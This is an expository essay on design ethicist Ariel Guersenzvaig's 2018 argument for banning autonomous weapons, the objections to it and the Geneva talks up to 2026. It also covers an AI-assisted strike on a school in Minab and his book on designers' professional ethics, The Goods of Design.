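# Ariel Guersenzvaig on design ethics and the case against autonomous weapons

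## Guersenzvaig's work and the rules of war behind his argument

Ariel Guersenzvaig is a design and technology ethicist in Barcelona and a professor at Elisava, the city's School of Design and Engineering. He teaches the ethics of technology and AI, and writes about designers' professional ethics and the effects of machine intelligence on society. *Ariel Guersenzvaig*, his Elisava faculty profile, lists a doctorate in design theory from the University of Southampton, a master's degree in ethics from the University of Birmingham, and more than twenty published papers and book chapters.

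Guersenzvaig's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a seven-page article in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, argues for banning such weapons before armies adopt them. *The Goods of Design*, a book on what designers owe to others as professionals, followed in 2021, and the American library journal *Choice* named it an Outstanding Academic Title for 2022. Since then he has written in English and Spanish on machine learning and on generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content on request. The weapons article needs the most background because its vocabulary comes from philosophers and lawyers who were thinking about soldiers.

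### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Guersenzvaig defines an autonomous weapon system as a robotic weapon "able to identify and engage a target without human intervention", where to engage a target is to attack it. The absence of human intervention is central to the definition, and he explains it by contrast with weapons that do a good deal by themselves. An automatic shotgun loads the next round and fires again with no further effort from the shooter, but it stops when the shooter releases the trigger. A remotely piloted drone may fly much of its route unaided, but a pilot still decides to launch the missile. A weapon is not autonomous under this definition if a person decides on the attack, however far that person is from the target and however much machinery is in between.

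Software that recommends targets is a more borderline case. Such a program might sift surveillance data and list buildings to strike, which an officer then approves or rejects one by one. On Guersenzvaig's definition this is not an autonomous weapon, since the officer's approval is a human intervention. But if the officer has twenty seconds for each building and cannot check the basis for the recommendation, that approval barely counts as intervention. Campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control" to address such cases. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) lists among the components of such control an operator who understands how the system works and can step in, and limits on where, for how long and against what the system may operate.

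Guersenzvaig's definition covers more than the popular name "killer robots" suggests. Human Rights Watch lists several weapons that have had some autonomy for years, including Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun, which shoot down incoming missiles, and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle in search of a target before diving on it. Read literally, Guersenzvaig's definition also covers a Phalanx gun that fires on a missile without human approval. His argument has little force there, because it concerns machines that might meet people they must not kill, and a gun firing at missiles is unlikely to. He leaves out robot soldiers like the Terminator, with general intelligence at or above the human level. He considers only what roboticists in 2018 thought feasible within years, which was a system competent in the single domain of war, as the program AlphaGo was at the board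 game Go.

Diplomats have since used nearly the same wording. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts that has discussed these weapons in Geneva, describes a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The experts marked this wording as provisional, on the understanding that no part of the draft was agreed until they had agreed on all of it.

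### Just war theory and the law of armed conflict

Just war theory is the tradition in ethics that concerns when a war is justified (*jus ad bellum*) and how those in it may fight (*jus in bello*). Guersenzvaig uses only the part about conduct, and takes his statement of its three principles from the philosopher Heather Widdows. Discrimination requires fighters to distinguish enemy combatants from non-combatants. Proportionality requires that an action's harm be proportionate to what it gains. Military necessity requires that the action be needed for the military end and do the least harm that will achieve that end.

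Under the principle of discrimination, an artillery commander may aim at an ammunition depot on the edge of a village and at the soldiers guarding it, but not at the villagers. The attack is disproportionate if the explosion would kill forty villagers and the depot holds only a few crates of rifle rounds, even though nobody has aimed at a villager. Shelling the depot is unnecessary if blocking the road would put it out of use just as well without killing anyone.

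The principles allow some villagers to die. Guersenzvaig uses the doctrine of double effect to explain how an act that causes serious harm can be permissible when the harm is an unintended effect of pursuing a good end. As usually stated, the doctrine requires that the act be permissible in itself, that the agent intend only the good effect, that the harm not be the means to that effect, and that the good be weighty enough to justify the harm. One commander might shell the depot, foreseeing that three villagers will die, while another shells the market square and kills three villagers so that the garrison will lose heart and surrender. Had the villagers all been away that day, the first plan would have worked just as well, but the second would have failed because it relied on their deaths to force the surrender.

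A civilian's death therefore does not by itself prove a breach of the principle of discrimination. The doctrine of double effect is also hard to apply to machines, because it depends on what an agent intends, and it is far from clear that a weapon intends anything. We can ask instead about the people who deploy the weapon, but a commander who releases one that cannot tell villagers from soldiers need not intend any villager's death either. The wrong in that case is indifference to whom the weapon hits. Double effect alone, at least in the bare form above, does not cover this very well, and the law covers it better.

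Guersenzvaig says he uses the traditionalist view of just war theory, which holds that soldiers on either side are legitimate targets, whatever the merits of their cause. Revisionists, the best known of whom is Jeff McMahan, deny this. They argue that a soldier who resists an unjust invasion has done nothing to forfeit the right not to be killed. To satisfy the revisionists, a machine would have to identify which side was in the right as well as who was a soldier. So the choice of the traditionalist view, if it favours anyone, favours the defenders of autonomous weapons.

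International humanitarian law is the body of treaties and customary rules that limits how armed conflict is conducted. Guersenzvaig treats it as a practical form of the moral principles of conduct in war, set out mainly in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their additional protocols of 1977. Lawyers use the term "distinction" for what philosophers call discrimination. The law also keeps the principle of proportionality and adds a duty of precaution. Those who plan an attack must do what they feasibly can to verify the target, and must call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one. The law allows attacks on a military factory but not on a school, and the killing of combatants but not of civilians or of soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered.

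A person's conduct, not just their uniform, determines which of these categories they fall into. A soldier gains protection by surrendering, and a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses it while doing so. The First Additional Protocol defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces, and requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Anyone applying the rule therefore has to judge what people are doing, and sometimes what they are about to do.

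Guersenzvaig says explicitly that the law interests him because it is close to just war theory, not as law. A government could therefore show that its weapon was lawful under the treaties it had ratified without answering his moral argument, though doing so would remove some of the evidence for it. He ends, however, by asking for a ban, which is a legal instrument that states have to agree on.

### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

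Most of the law of war governs how any weapon may be used, but some weapons are unlawful per se, meaning that every use of them breaks the law. Guersenzvaig gives the example of a biological weapon. An army could in theory direct one at a legitimate military target, but the infected soldiers could then pass the disease to civilians in a way that nobody can predict or contain. He contrasts this with the AK-47 assault rifle, which is lawful because soldiers can use it within the rules, even though a soldier who uses one to coerce civilians or execute prisoners commits a crime.

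The First Additional Protocol supports the distinction better than the two examples do. It classes an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker uses a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or one whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. A biological weapon has the second defect, because an attacker can aim it at a barracks but cannot control how the disease spreads afterwards. An autonomous weapon that mistook farmers for soldiers would have the first, because it would hit the wrong people, though its effects might go no further. The analogy with disease is therefore less close than it appears, although either defect is enough to make a weapon unlawful per se.

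Guersenzvaig also mentions chemical and biological weapons, anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers, which states have banned or restricted by particular treaties. A soldier can aim a blinding laser precisely at a single enemy, and the case against it rested on the separate rule against superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering. States may therefore ban a weapon that soldiers can aim at combatants alone. They may also ban a weapon before any army has put it into general use, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995.

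Showing that a weapon is unlawful per se is much harder than showing that soldiers could misuse it. Anyone who wants to ban autonomous weapons under the principle of discrimination has to show that they are unlawful per se, because an autonomous weapon that is safe in some places and dangerous in others seems more like a rifle than like a disease used as a weapon.

### The campaign for a ban and the talks in Geneva

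The public dispute was more than five years old when Guersenzvaig joined it. *Losing Humanity*, published in November 2012 by Human Rights Watch and the human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, argued that fully autonomous weapons would be inconsistent with international humanitarian law and would put more civilians at risk, and asked states to prohibit them in advance. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch helped to found, began work in 2013 and had 270 member organisations by 2025. In 2015 about 1,500 researchers in AI and robotics signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which they described as a third revolution in warfare after gunpowder and nuclear arms. They mainly feared an arms race that would end in cheap, mass-produced killing machines. Better target recognition would not answer this objection, which is separate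 from the concern about telling soldiers and civilians apart.

Guersenzvaig also lists the attractions of autonomous weapons. They cost less than crewed weapons and keep soldiers out of danger, and some researchers thought engineers could program them to obey the law. Military authorities in the United States and the Netherlands had spoken well of them.

States took up autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which the parties set up a formal group of governmental experts. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, "without prejudging its nature" (quoted by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office,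 2025). This left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. That October the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called for new law. Guterres wanted states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument" (quoted by Stop Killer Robots, 2023).

A second track runs through the UN General Assembly in New York, where every member state has a vote and none has a veto. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). In its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, the vote was 161 to 3 in November 2024 (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024) and 156 to 5 a year later (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025).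 In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). A state could vote for the 2024 or 2025 resolution without wanting a ban, because the first provided for consultations in New York and the second asked the Geneva group to finish its elements with a view to future negotiations.

The Geneva group finished on time. Its chair told a preparatory meeting that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations transcript, 2026). *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in Arab News, reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons. Since the convention has 128 parties, the number mostly reflects a lack of objections. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026) called the report heavily watered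 down. He writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and gives the most detailed account of what happened next.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States then proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The ICRC had wanted binding rules within a year.

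The states then argued over wording. The majority had begun with a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Løvold's account, they gave up "protocol" during Friday night, first for an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions and then for "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which they still proposed to "negotiate". Russia reportedly refused both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three on Saturday morning, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been dropped. Løvold favours one side, and parts of his account rest on what delegates told one another in the corridors, but the news agencies agree with him on the result. The Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) describes an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with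 no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

As of December 2026, there is no treaty on autonomous weapons and no mandate to negotiate one. The ordinary law of war still applies to them as it does to rifles, so NPR overstates the case when it concludes that they will stay unregulated for at least two years. In the same report, ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds says that the commander who uses such a weapon remains responsible for the lawfulness of the attack. But there is no rule specifically on autonomous weapons, as there is for blinding lasers.

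Human Rights Watch's demand has also changed since 2018. It no longer asks for a single ban on all autonomous weapons. It wants states to prohibit systems that work without meaningful human control and systems that target people, and to regulate the rest. It also wants them to negotiate in a forum that decides by vote, which rules out the convention, where any one party can block a decision. There are precedents for negotiating elsewhere. States that gave up on the same convention wrote the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines outside it, and in 2017 a conference convened by the General Assembly adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States have not joined either treaty.

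## Do autonomous weapons fail the principle of discrimination?

Guersenzvaig's 2018 argument has four steps, though he does not number them:

1. Lethal force in war is permissible only if those who use it discriminate between combatants and non-combatants.
2. Current autonomous weapons cannot draw that distinction well enough.
3. A weapon that cannot draw it is unlawful and wrong to use.
4. States should therefore ban autonomous weapons, or at least suspend their use.

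Hardly anyone in the debate rejects the principle of discrimination, but applying it to a weapon is not straightforward. A rifle cannot tell a soldier from a villager, but nobody thinks rifles are unlawful for that reason, because the person firing makes that distinction. A commander decides when and where to release an autonomous weapon, and the weapon then selects its targets. The weapon's poor discrimination matters only if the commander's choice of time and place leaves civilians in danger.

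### Can a machine tell a fighter from a civilian?

Guersenzvaig relies on the roboticist Noel Sharkey, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, for evidence that machines cannot discriminate. Sharkey made three objections. First, cameras and other sensors may show that something is a human being, but not much more. Second, a computer needs a precise specification of what to detect, and nobody has a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code. Third, even a machine with excellent sensors would lack the understanding of context that such decisions need.

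Guersenzvaig accepted that image-recognition software could tell a uniformed soldier from a civilian. Facebook had published an example of such software correctly labelling a woman and two policemen in a photograph. But he thought the objections about sensing and definition still held for fighters without uniforms. He also expected that once an army had effective weapons that identified targets by their uniforms, its enemies would stop wearing uniforms, which would put civilians at greater risk.

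That prediction is doubtful. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two lawyers at the US Naval War College, note in *Out of the Loop* that weaker forces have posed as civilians for centuries to escape weapons with human operators. Regular armies mostly still wear uniforms, partly because a fighter caught in disguise can lose the protections of a prisoner of war. Besides, a weapon that fired only at people in uniform would not fire at an enemy in civilian clothes. Civilians would be in more danger only if the weapon's owners then let it attack on weaker evidence. They might well do so in a war that was going badly, but that would be their decision rather than a limit of the technology.

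Guersenzvaig illustrates the lack of context with a sausage pizza, an example from Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer. A person who sees a picture of the pizza knows at once whether it is vegetarian. Facebook's software could label objects in a picture but could not answer that question.

This example was out of date by 2026. General-purpose models that accept images can identify the pizza as not vegetarian, explain why, and describe what people in a street photograph appear to be doing. They also weaken the objection about definitions, because they learn categories from examples and don't need a programmer to define them. Someone still has to decide which examples show civilians, so the machine's classifications in doubtful cases reflect that person's judgement.

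The claim that machines cannot use context at all is no longer plausible, so the premise now concerns how reliable they are in war. A picture of a man digging beside a road at night may not show whether he is burying a bomb or mending a pipe, and a better model cannot recover information that the sensors did not collect. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, adds that in some places men carry rifles as a matter of honour, and that a gravely wounded soldier can look much like one lying in ambush. People find these cases hard too, though a patrol can sometimes wait or question a neighbour. Success with ordinary photographs is also weak evidence of how a machine will perform on a battlefield where the enemy is trying to fool it.

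The philosopher Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, thinks critics have overstated what the law requires. A soldier who wants to surrender must signal this clearly, for example by laying down arms and raising both hands, and machines can recognise such gestures without reading anyone's mind. The duty to spare the wounded depends on what an attacker can reasonably know, so it demands more of an infantryman in a trench than of a pilot overhead. Where fighters wear no uniforms, Wood thinks both soldiers and machines should hold fire until someone takes a direct part in the fighting, for instance by pointing a weapon at troops. A cautious machine would not fire on many lookouts, or on people directing mortar fire by telephone, because it could not be sure about them.

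That caution means missing some fighters, but an army might have to accept this when civilians greatly outnumber fighters. Suppose a weapon searches a town of 1,000 people, 40 of whom are fighters (the example is not Guersenzvaig's). Its classifier correctly identifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians. It flags 0.95 × 40 = 38 fighters and 0.05 × 960 = 48 civilians, so 56% of the 86 people it flags are civilians. Among 500 fighters and 500 civilians, the same classifier would flag 475 fighters and 25 civilians, so only 5% of those flagged would be civilians.

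To find 38 fighters in the town while keeping civilians to 5% of the people it flags, the classifier would have to identify civilians correctly 99.8% of the time. A second check would help much more if its errors were independent of the first check's, since both would then misidentify only two or three civilians. But a broom that looks like a rifle in one image will probably look like a rifle in the next. A human sentry with the same error rates would do just as badly. Laboratory accuracy is therefore not enough to judge whether a weapon discriminates well enough, because its performance also depends on who is in the area. Under the law's presumption of civilian status, a 44% chance that someone is a fighter is clearly a case of doubt.

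### The empty desert and the roaming machine

Following Sharkey, Guersenzvaig treats a weapon that cannot discriminate as one that nobody can aim properly, and therefore as unlawful per se. Schmitt and Thurnher answer with the example of a tank formation in a remote desert. An army could lawfully attack the tanks with a weapon that cannot discriminate, because there are no civilians nearby, but it could not lawfully use the same weapon on a road with both military and civilian traffic. By their test, a weapon is unlawful per se only if every possible use would put civilians at excessive risk.

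Autonomous weapons have a precedent in the Scud missiles that Iraq fired during the Gulf War of 1990–91, which Schmitt (2013) discusses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. The missiles were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful, but Iraq could still have used them lawfully against troops in open desert.

Guersenzvaig replies that autonomous weapons are different because their intrinsic characteristic is the ability to move about in search of targets. He argues that this makes it absurd to think anyone could know in advance that a battlefield is safe.

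But his definition does not require a weapon to move, and a fixed gun can meet it. Mobile weapons can also be restricted in where and how long they operate. Schmitt and Thurnher had already said that human operators would set the area of operations, and engineers can make a weapon shut down after a set time. Sparrow, who supports a ban, accepts much of this. He thinks machines confined to a "kill box" might distinguish tanks, aircraft or naval vessels from civilian objects very reliably, perhaps better than people do, although recognising a crippled ship or a surrendering crew would remain difficult. He concludes that autonomous weapons are not inherently indiscriminate.

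The desert case refutes the claim that all autonomous weapons are unlawful per se, but a ban can be justified without that claim. An army could lay anti-personnel mines in a fenced and guarded stretch of desert without endangering civilians. Most states have banned such mines anyway, because in practice armies lost track of minefields and left live mines behind. If limits on where and when autonomous weapons operate proved just as unreliable, Guersenzvaig's worry about roaming would support a ban even though some uses were lawful.

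Wood takes the legal reply further by arguing that distinction governs attacks, not weapons, so it can rule out particular deployments but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future systems. He imagines an enemy command centre in a city with five to ten civilians inside, and assumes that its military value would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that the law would forbid the bomb and require the drone, since the drone does less harm.

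Wood rejects the objection that the bomb kills civilians incidentally whereas the drone singles them out. Wood argues that the drone is not an agent and cannot attack anyone in the legal sense. The attacker is the commander, whose target is the building in both cases.

The drone is hard to refuse if those are the only two options, but a drone that sent each image to a person before firing might also spare the cleaners. If it did, the duty of precaution that Wood relies on would favour it where it was feasible. His reply also depends on the command centre being a military objective. A commander who sends the same drone through a village to look for fighters cannot say that the village is the target. Wood has shown that a weapon known to misidentify people can be the lawful choice, which defeats a blanket ban based on distinction alone. But his example gives little support to using such weapons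 to search for fighters among civilians.

### Rules and precaution

Guersenzvaig bases the ban on more than unlawfulness. He says he builds on Sharkey's concerns from a rule-utilitarian and a precautionary approach. Rule utilitarians judge an act by whether it follows the rule that would have the best consequences if people generally adopted it. On this view, the desert case is a much weaker argument against a ban. A ban would forbid some attacks on tanks that would harm no non-combatants, but it could still be the better rule if armies allowed to use these weapons in deserts went on to use them in towns. Guersenzvaig claims that autonomous weapons, if deployed with the technology of 2018, would not do the most to reduce harm to non-combatants.

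That claim is about consequences, so it has to be tested against the alternatives. Schmitt and Thurnher object that a ban based on guesses about future systems might rule out weapons that would harm fewer civilians than existing ones. A rule that allowed autonomous weapons at sea and against missiles but forbade using them to hunt people might also do better than a total ban or general permission. Rule utilitarianism gives no reason to prefer the simplest rule unless simple rules are easier to enforce.

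When an action might cause grave and irreversible harm, the precautionary approach requires the people who want to take it to show that it is safe enough. This suits a weapon whose error rate in combat is unknown. But delaying the weapon also harms people if it would have replaced something worse, as the drone does in Wood's example.

Both grounds also depend on the state of the technology. Guersenzvaig accepts this when he offers a lesser alternative to a ban, a moratorium that would give researchers, civil society and governments time to discuss the deeper questions. His argument from discrimination supports a moratorium better than a permanent ban, since better machines could remove the reason for a ban.

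### If machines became better than soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin expects machines to improve that much. As Sparrow summarises his case, a robot could take greater risks to confirm a target because its own survival matters less. It would also have better sensors, combine information faster, and would not feel the fear or anger that leads soldiers to commit crimes. Arkin compares robots with how soldiers actually behave in war, and he has cited the attitudes and conduct of American troops in Iraq to argue that soldiers often behave badly.

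Schmitt gives two cases of human error. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American F-15 pilots made a close visual pass over two American helicopters in northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down.

Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that philosophers apply a double standard when they expect self-driving cars to cope with police officers' hand signals and drivers who break the rules, yet doubt that weapons could recognise combatants. He considers the two tasks about equally hard. The comparison is useful against the view that machine perception is hopeless in general. But fighters have every reason to mislead a weapon, while other drivers rarely disguise themselves to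 deceive a car. Dombrovszki acknowledges camouflage and mimicry but claims that everyone has an interest in a clear line between combatants and civilians, which is not true of fighters who hide among civilians.

Sparrow replies to Arkin that doing better than soldiers is the wrong standard. If a soldier negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, it is no excuse that other soldiers typically kill three. We can demand perfect compliance from people because they can always refrain from deliberately targeting civilians. Sending out a machine that will predictably break the rules is therefore acceptable only if nothing matters except the number of dead civilians.

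This is a fair point about what excuses an individual, but it is less convincing as advice to a commander who has to send either troops or a machine. A commander who knows that the available troops will kill more civilians than the machine needs a reason to send the troops anyway. The civilians at risk would probably prefer the machine. Sparrow replies that this preference is not real consent, since the attacker has given them a choice between two threats. That is true, but they still have a good reason to prefer the smaller threat.

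Guersenzvaig accepts that Arkin may be right, but he says that discrimination is necessary, not sufficient, for killing to be permissible. A machine may correctly identify an enemy soldier who poses no real threat, or whose death would bring no proportionate military advantage. A sufficiently capable machine might learn to judge those things too, so he also argues that an unsupervised automated process should not have the authority to start using lethal force, however well it performs, because it cannot stand in a relationship of respect to the person it kills.

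He takes this argument from Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, who founded the robot arms control committee with Sharkey and Jürgen Altmann. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues that the human rights to life and due process create a duty not to give a machine the power to initiate lethal force unless a human being has determined, in each case, that the force is legitimate. Greater accuracy would not satisfy this duty, just as a reliable program for predicting guilt would not replace a trial. But soldiers do not owe one another anything like a trial. An artillery crew that shells a trench may know nothing about the individuals in it. Asaro has to explain why a decision to shell the whole trench satisfies the duty but a decision to release a machine over it does not.

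Sparrow starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person. When a machine chooses the target, nobody has decided that this particular person should die, and Sparrow finds that profoundly disrespectful. He also raises the best objection to his argument, which is that if the machine is only a tool, the relationship that matters is between the victim and the officer who released it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away does not know who will die there either.

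Sparrow therefore relies on convention instead. He argues that what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on shared understandings, as with the bodies of the dead, and he cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots licensed to kill people. He admits that this makes the case weaker than many critics would like, though he thinks it can still support a treaty. The case would weaken further if the public got used to such weapons. But unlike the argument from discrimination, it would still apply to a machine that made no mistakes.

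### Who answers for a wrongful death

If a soldier murders a civilian, a court can try the soldier, and perhaps a commander who failed to prevent the crime. Asaro worries that if an autonomous weapon killed a civilian, there might be nobody to try. The machine has no criminal intent, and its behaviour may be so unpredictable that blaming the operator would be unfair. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap or an accountability gap.

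Wood argues that there is no responsibility gap when a weapon behaves predictably, because the person who chose to use it is responsible for its effects. This argument works for his drone, which the commander knows tends to target mops. It works less well for a learning system that fails in a way nobody foresaw, although releasing a weapon one does not understand may be culpable.

Guersenzvaig points to the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's proposal for a category of "war torts", serious violations of international humanitarian law for which the state would be responsible. A tort is a wrong for which a court can impose liability, usually by ordering compensation, without convicting anyone of a crime. Victims could then have a claim against the state even if no individual was guilty. This would not close the gap in criminal blame, but it would give governments a financial reason not to deploy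 unreliable weapons.

### The school in Minab

A strike in 2026 shows how much Guersenzvaig's definition leaves out. During the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) cites press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

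Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, The Next Web, June 2026).

If a person did make the final decision, Maven was not an autonomous weapon system by Guersenzvaig's definition, and the ban he proposed would not have applied to it. Yet he feared just this kind of failure to distinguish a school from a military target. If the intelligence was out of date, better image recognition might not have helped unless someone had also taken a new picture. Ignoring warnings, which the officials complained about, and relying too much on AI are both human failures.

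A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. Several teams may have worked at once, and planners may have chosen many targets beforehand, so we can't infer from this average how long anyone spent on the school. The length of the review makes no difference under Guersenzvaig's definition, but it would under a requirement of meaningful human control. Under that requirement, investigators would have to find out what the person who approved the strike knew about the building and whether there was time to check.

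## What designers owe to others: The Goods of Design

Guersenzvaig's weapons article is about what states should forbid, whereas *The Goods of Design* (Guersenzvaig, 2021) is about what designers should do in their own, mostly ordinary, jobs. He asks what ends they should pursue when they plan a banking app, a station waiting room or a school textbook. He argues that designers affect how everyone lives but lack the widely shared principles that nurses, engineers and journalists have. He writes for designers whose bosses ask for something they would reject as private people, and who wonder whether "it's my job" is a good enough answer, which he thinks it isn't. He leaves aside dilemmas such as whom a driverless car should kill, because few designers face them.

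### Virtue ethics and the idea of a practice

Utilitarians judge acts by their consequences, and followers of Immanuel Kant judge them by principles that everyone could adopt. Virtue ethics starts from the questions of what sort of person to be and what makes a human life go well. An honest person usually tells the truth but, in Guersenzvaig's example, may praise a bad dinner out of gratitude to the cook.

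He takes his version from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued in *After Virtue* that people acquire virtues through practices. A practice in this sense is a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. Medicine is a practice, but stitching on its own is not. Newcomers have to accept the best standards practitioners have reached so far, though they may criticise those standards later.

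Guersenzvaig uses surfing as an everyday example. People may surf to kill time or collect likes on Instagram, but these are external goods because they can be had in many other ways. Riding inside the barrel of a wave is an internal good, because only someone who surfs can experience it. Surfers also have standards of conduct, and look down on anyone who greedily takes another surfer's wave. Trying to surf well by these standards takes perseverance and humility, and so helps a person develop them.

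MacIntyre held that an internal good belongs to one practice alone. Guersenzvaig disagrees, because the self-control that a surfer develops is much like a climber's. His objection is sensible, but it makes internal goods harder to identify. He now counts a good as internal if it is "genuinely attached" to the practice, and we can't judge that without knowing what the practice is for.

### From profession to purpose

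Guersenzvaig calls an occupation a profession if it requires long training and intellectual judgement and serves an important part of other people's well-being, whether or not it has prestige or requires a licence. Design has its own degrees and research journals, and its problems are usually too ill-defined to solve by rote. It is harder to show that design serves the public, since designers also manipulate people, encourage needless consumption and cause harm they did not foresee. Part of his answer is that commitment to the profession can deter designers from exploitative work, but this is more a hope about individual designers than a description of the industry.

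Guersenzvaig begins his search for design's purpose with work that designers already recognise as excellent. A good transit map helps people get around a city, a clear ballot helps them vote, and a better process for diagnosing breast cancer shortens an anxious wait. Each extends what people can do, know or experience. He then asks why a designer would want to do this. A road sign is legible for the sake of safety, and safety matters because it helps people live well. Since professions exist to serve others' well-being, he concludes that designers should expand people's capabilities so that they can flourish.

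In *The Role of Designers in Society*, Fehér, Ventura and Guersenzvaig define a capability as an effective freedom to do or be something valuable. Designers can take such freedoms away as well as add to them. In the interview *Entangled in Technology*, Guersenzvaig and Hallimäe (2022) discuss banks that close branches and move customers online. Older people who used to manage their own money then have to ask their grandchildren for help. Younger customers may find online banking more convenient, and the stated purpose does not settle how to weigh their gain against the older customers' loss.

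A designer who tries to make other people flourish may become paternalistic. Guersenzvaig imagines a credit card that blocks the purchase of a large sugary drink because the owner's health monitor disallows it. He replies that capabilities are opportunities, which people may decline, and that those affected must have a say in the project's goals. Fehér and colleagues add that having a say includes influence over the agenda and over which solutions are possible, not just being consulted. That works well when the participants broadly agree, but someone still has to choose between them when their aims conflict, as when cyclists and drivers want the same strip of road.

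### Why he doubts codes of ethics

The World Design Organization, an international body for industrial design, has a code of ethics with articles on benefiting the client, benefiting the user, protecting the earth's ecosystem, enriching cultural identity and benefiting the profession. The articles are not ranked, so a designer whose client wants cheap disposable packaging cannot tell whether the client or the ecosystem comes first. AIGA, an American association of designers, expects its members to refuse instructions that would infringe human rights. Few people would dispute this rule, but most requests designers get fall outside it.

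The philosopher John Ladd called the idea of a professional code absurd, because ethics presupposes people who decide for themselves. Guersenzvaig thinks this goes too far, since a code's articles are so vague that nobody can apply them without judgement. But a designer who can spot a moral problem and work out how a vague article applies to it hardly needs the code.

He also cites a 2018 experiment by Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Reading the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had no observed effect on their decisions, even when the researchers told them to consider it. This is good evidence against just giving people a code to read, but weaker evidence against a code that a professional body enforces, because nobody in the experiment could lose a licence.

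Designers will not look up a rule if they do not notice that a situation raises a moral question. Noticing is a skill, and Guersenzvaig thinks designers learn it through their work and by arguing with other designers about what good work is. In *The goods of design*, a lecture in Estonia, Guersenzvaig (2022) described this as cultivating ethics "from within the practice". He does not rule out a useful code, but thinks designers need a developed professional ethics before they can write one. However, he underrates one advantage of a specific rule, which is that it lets an employee tell a manager that the profession forbids something and that any replacement would have to refuse too.

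### Responsibility as care

Guersenzvaig is more interested in responsibility as a character trait than in its common senses of a duty, such as meeting a deadline, or blame for something that went wrong. Following the ethicist Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist, he says this trait consists of care, moral imagination and practical wisdom. Moral imagination is the ability to see a situation from other people's positions, and practical wisdom is the ability to judge what to do about it.

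Hired electric scooters, for instance, often end up lying across pavements, where they block wheelchairs and prams. The terms of use oblige the rider to park properly, so strictly speaking the rider is responsible, not the designer of the service. A responsible designer would still treat the blocked pavement as their own concern. They might change how riders return the scooters, or persuade the client to widen a brief that mentions only the rider's convenience. Guersenzvaig thinks sympathy for pedestrians is not enough unless the designer acts on it.

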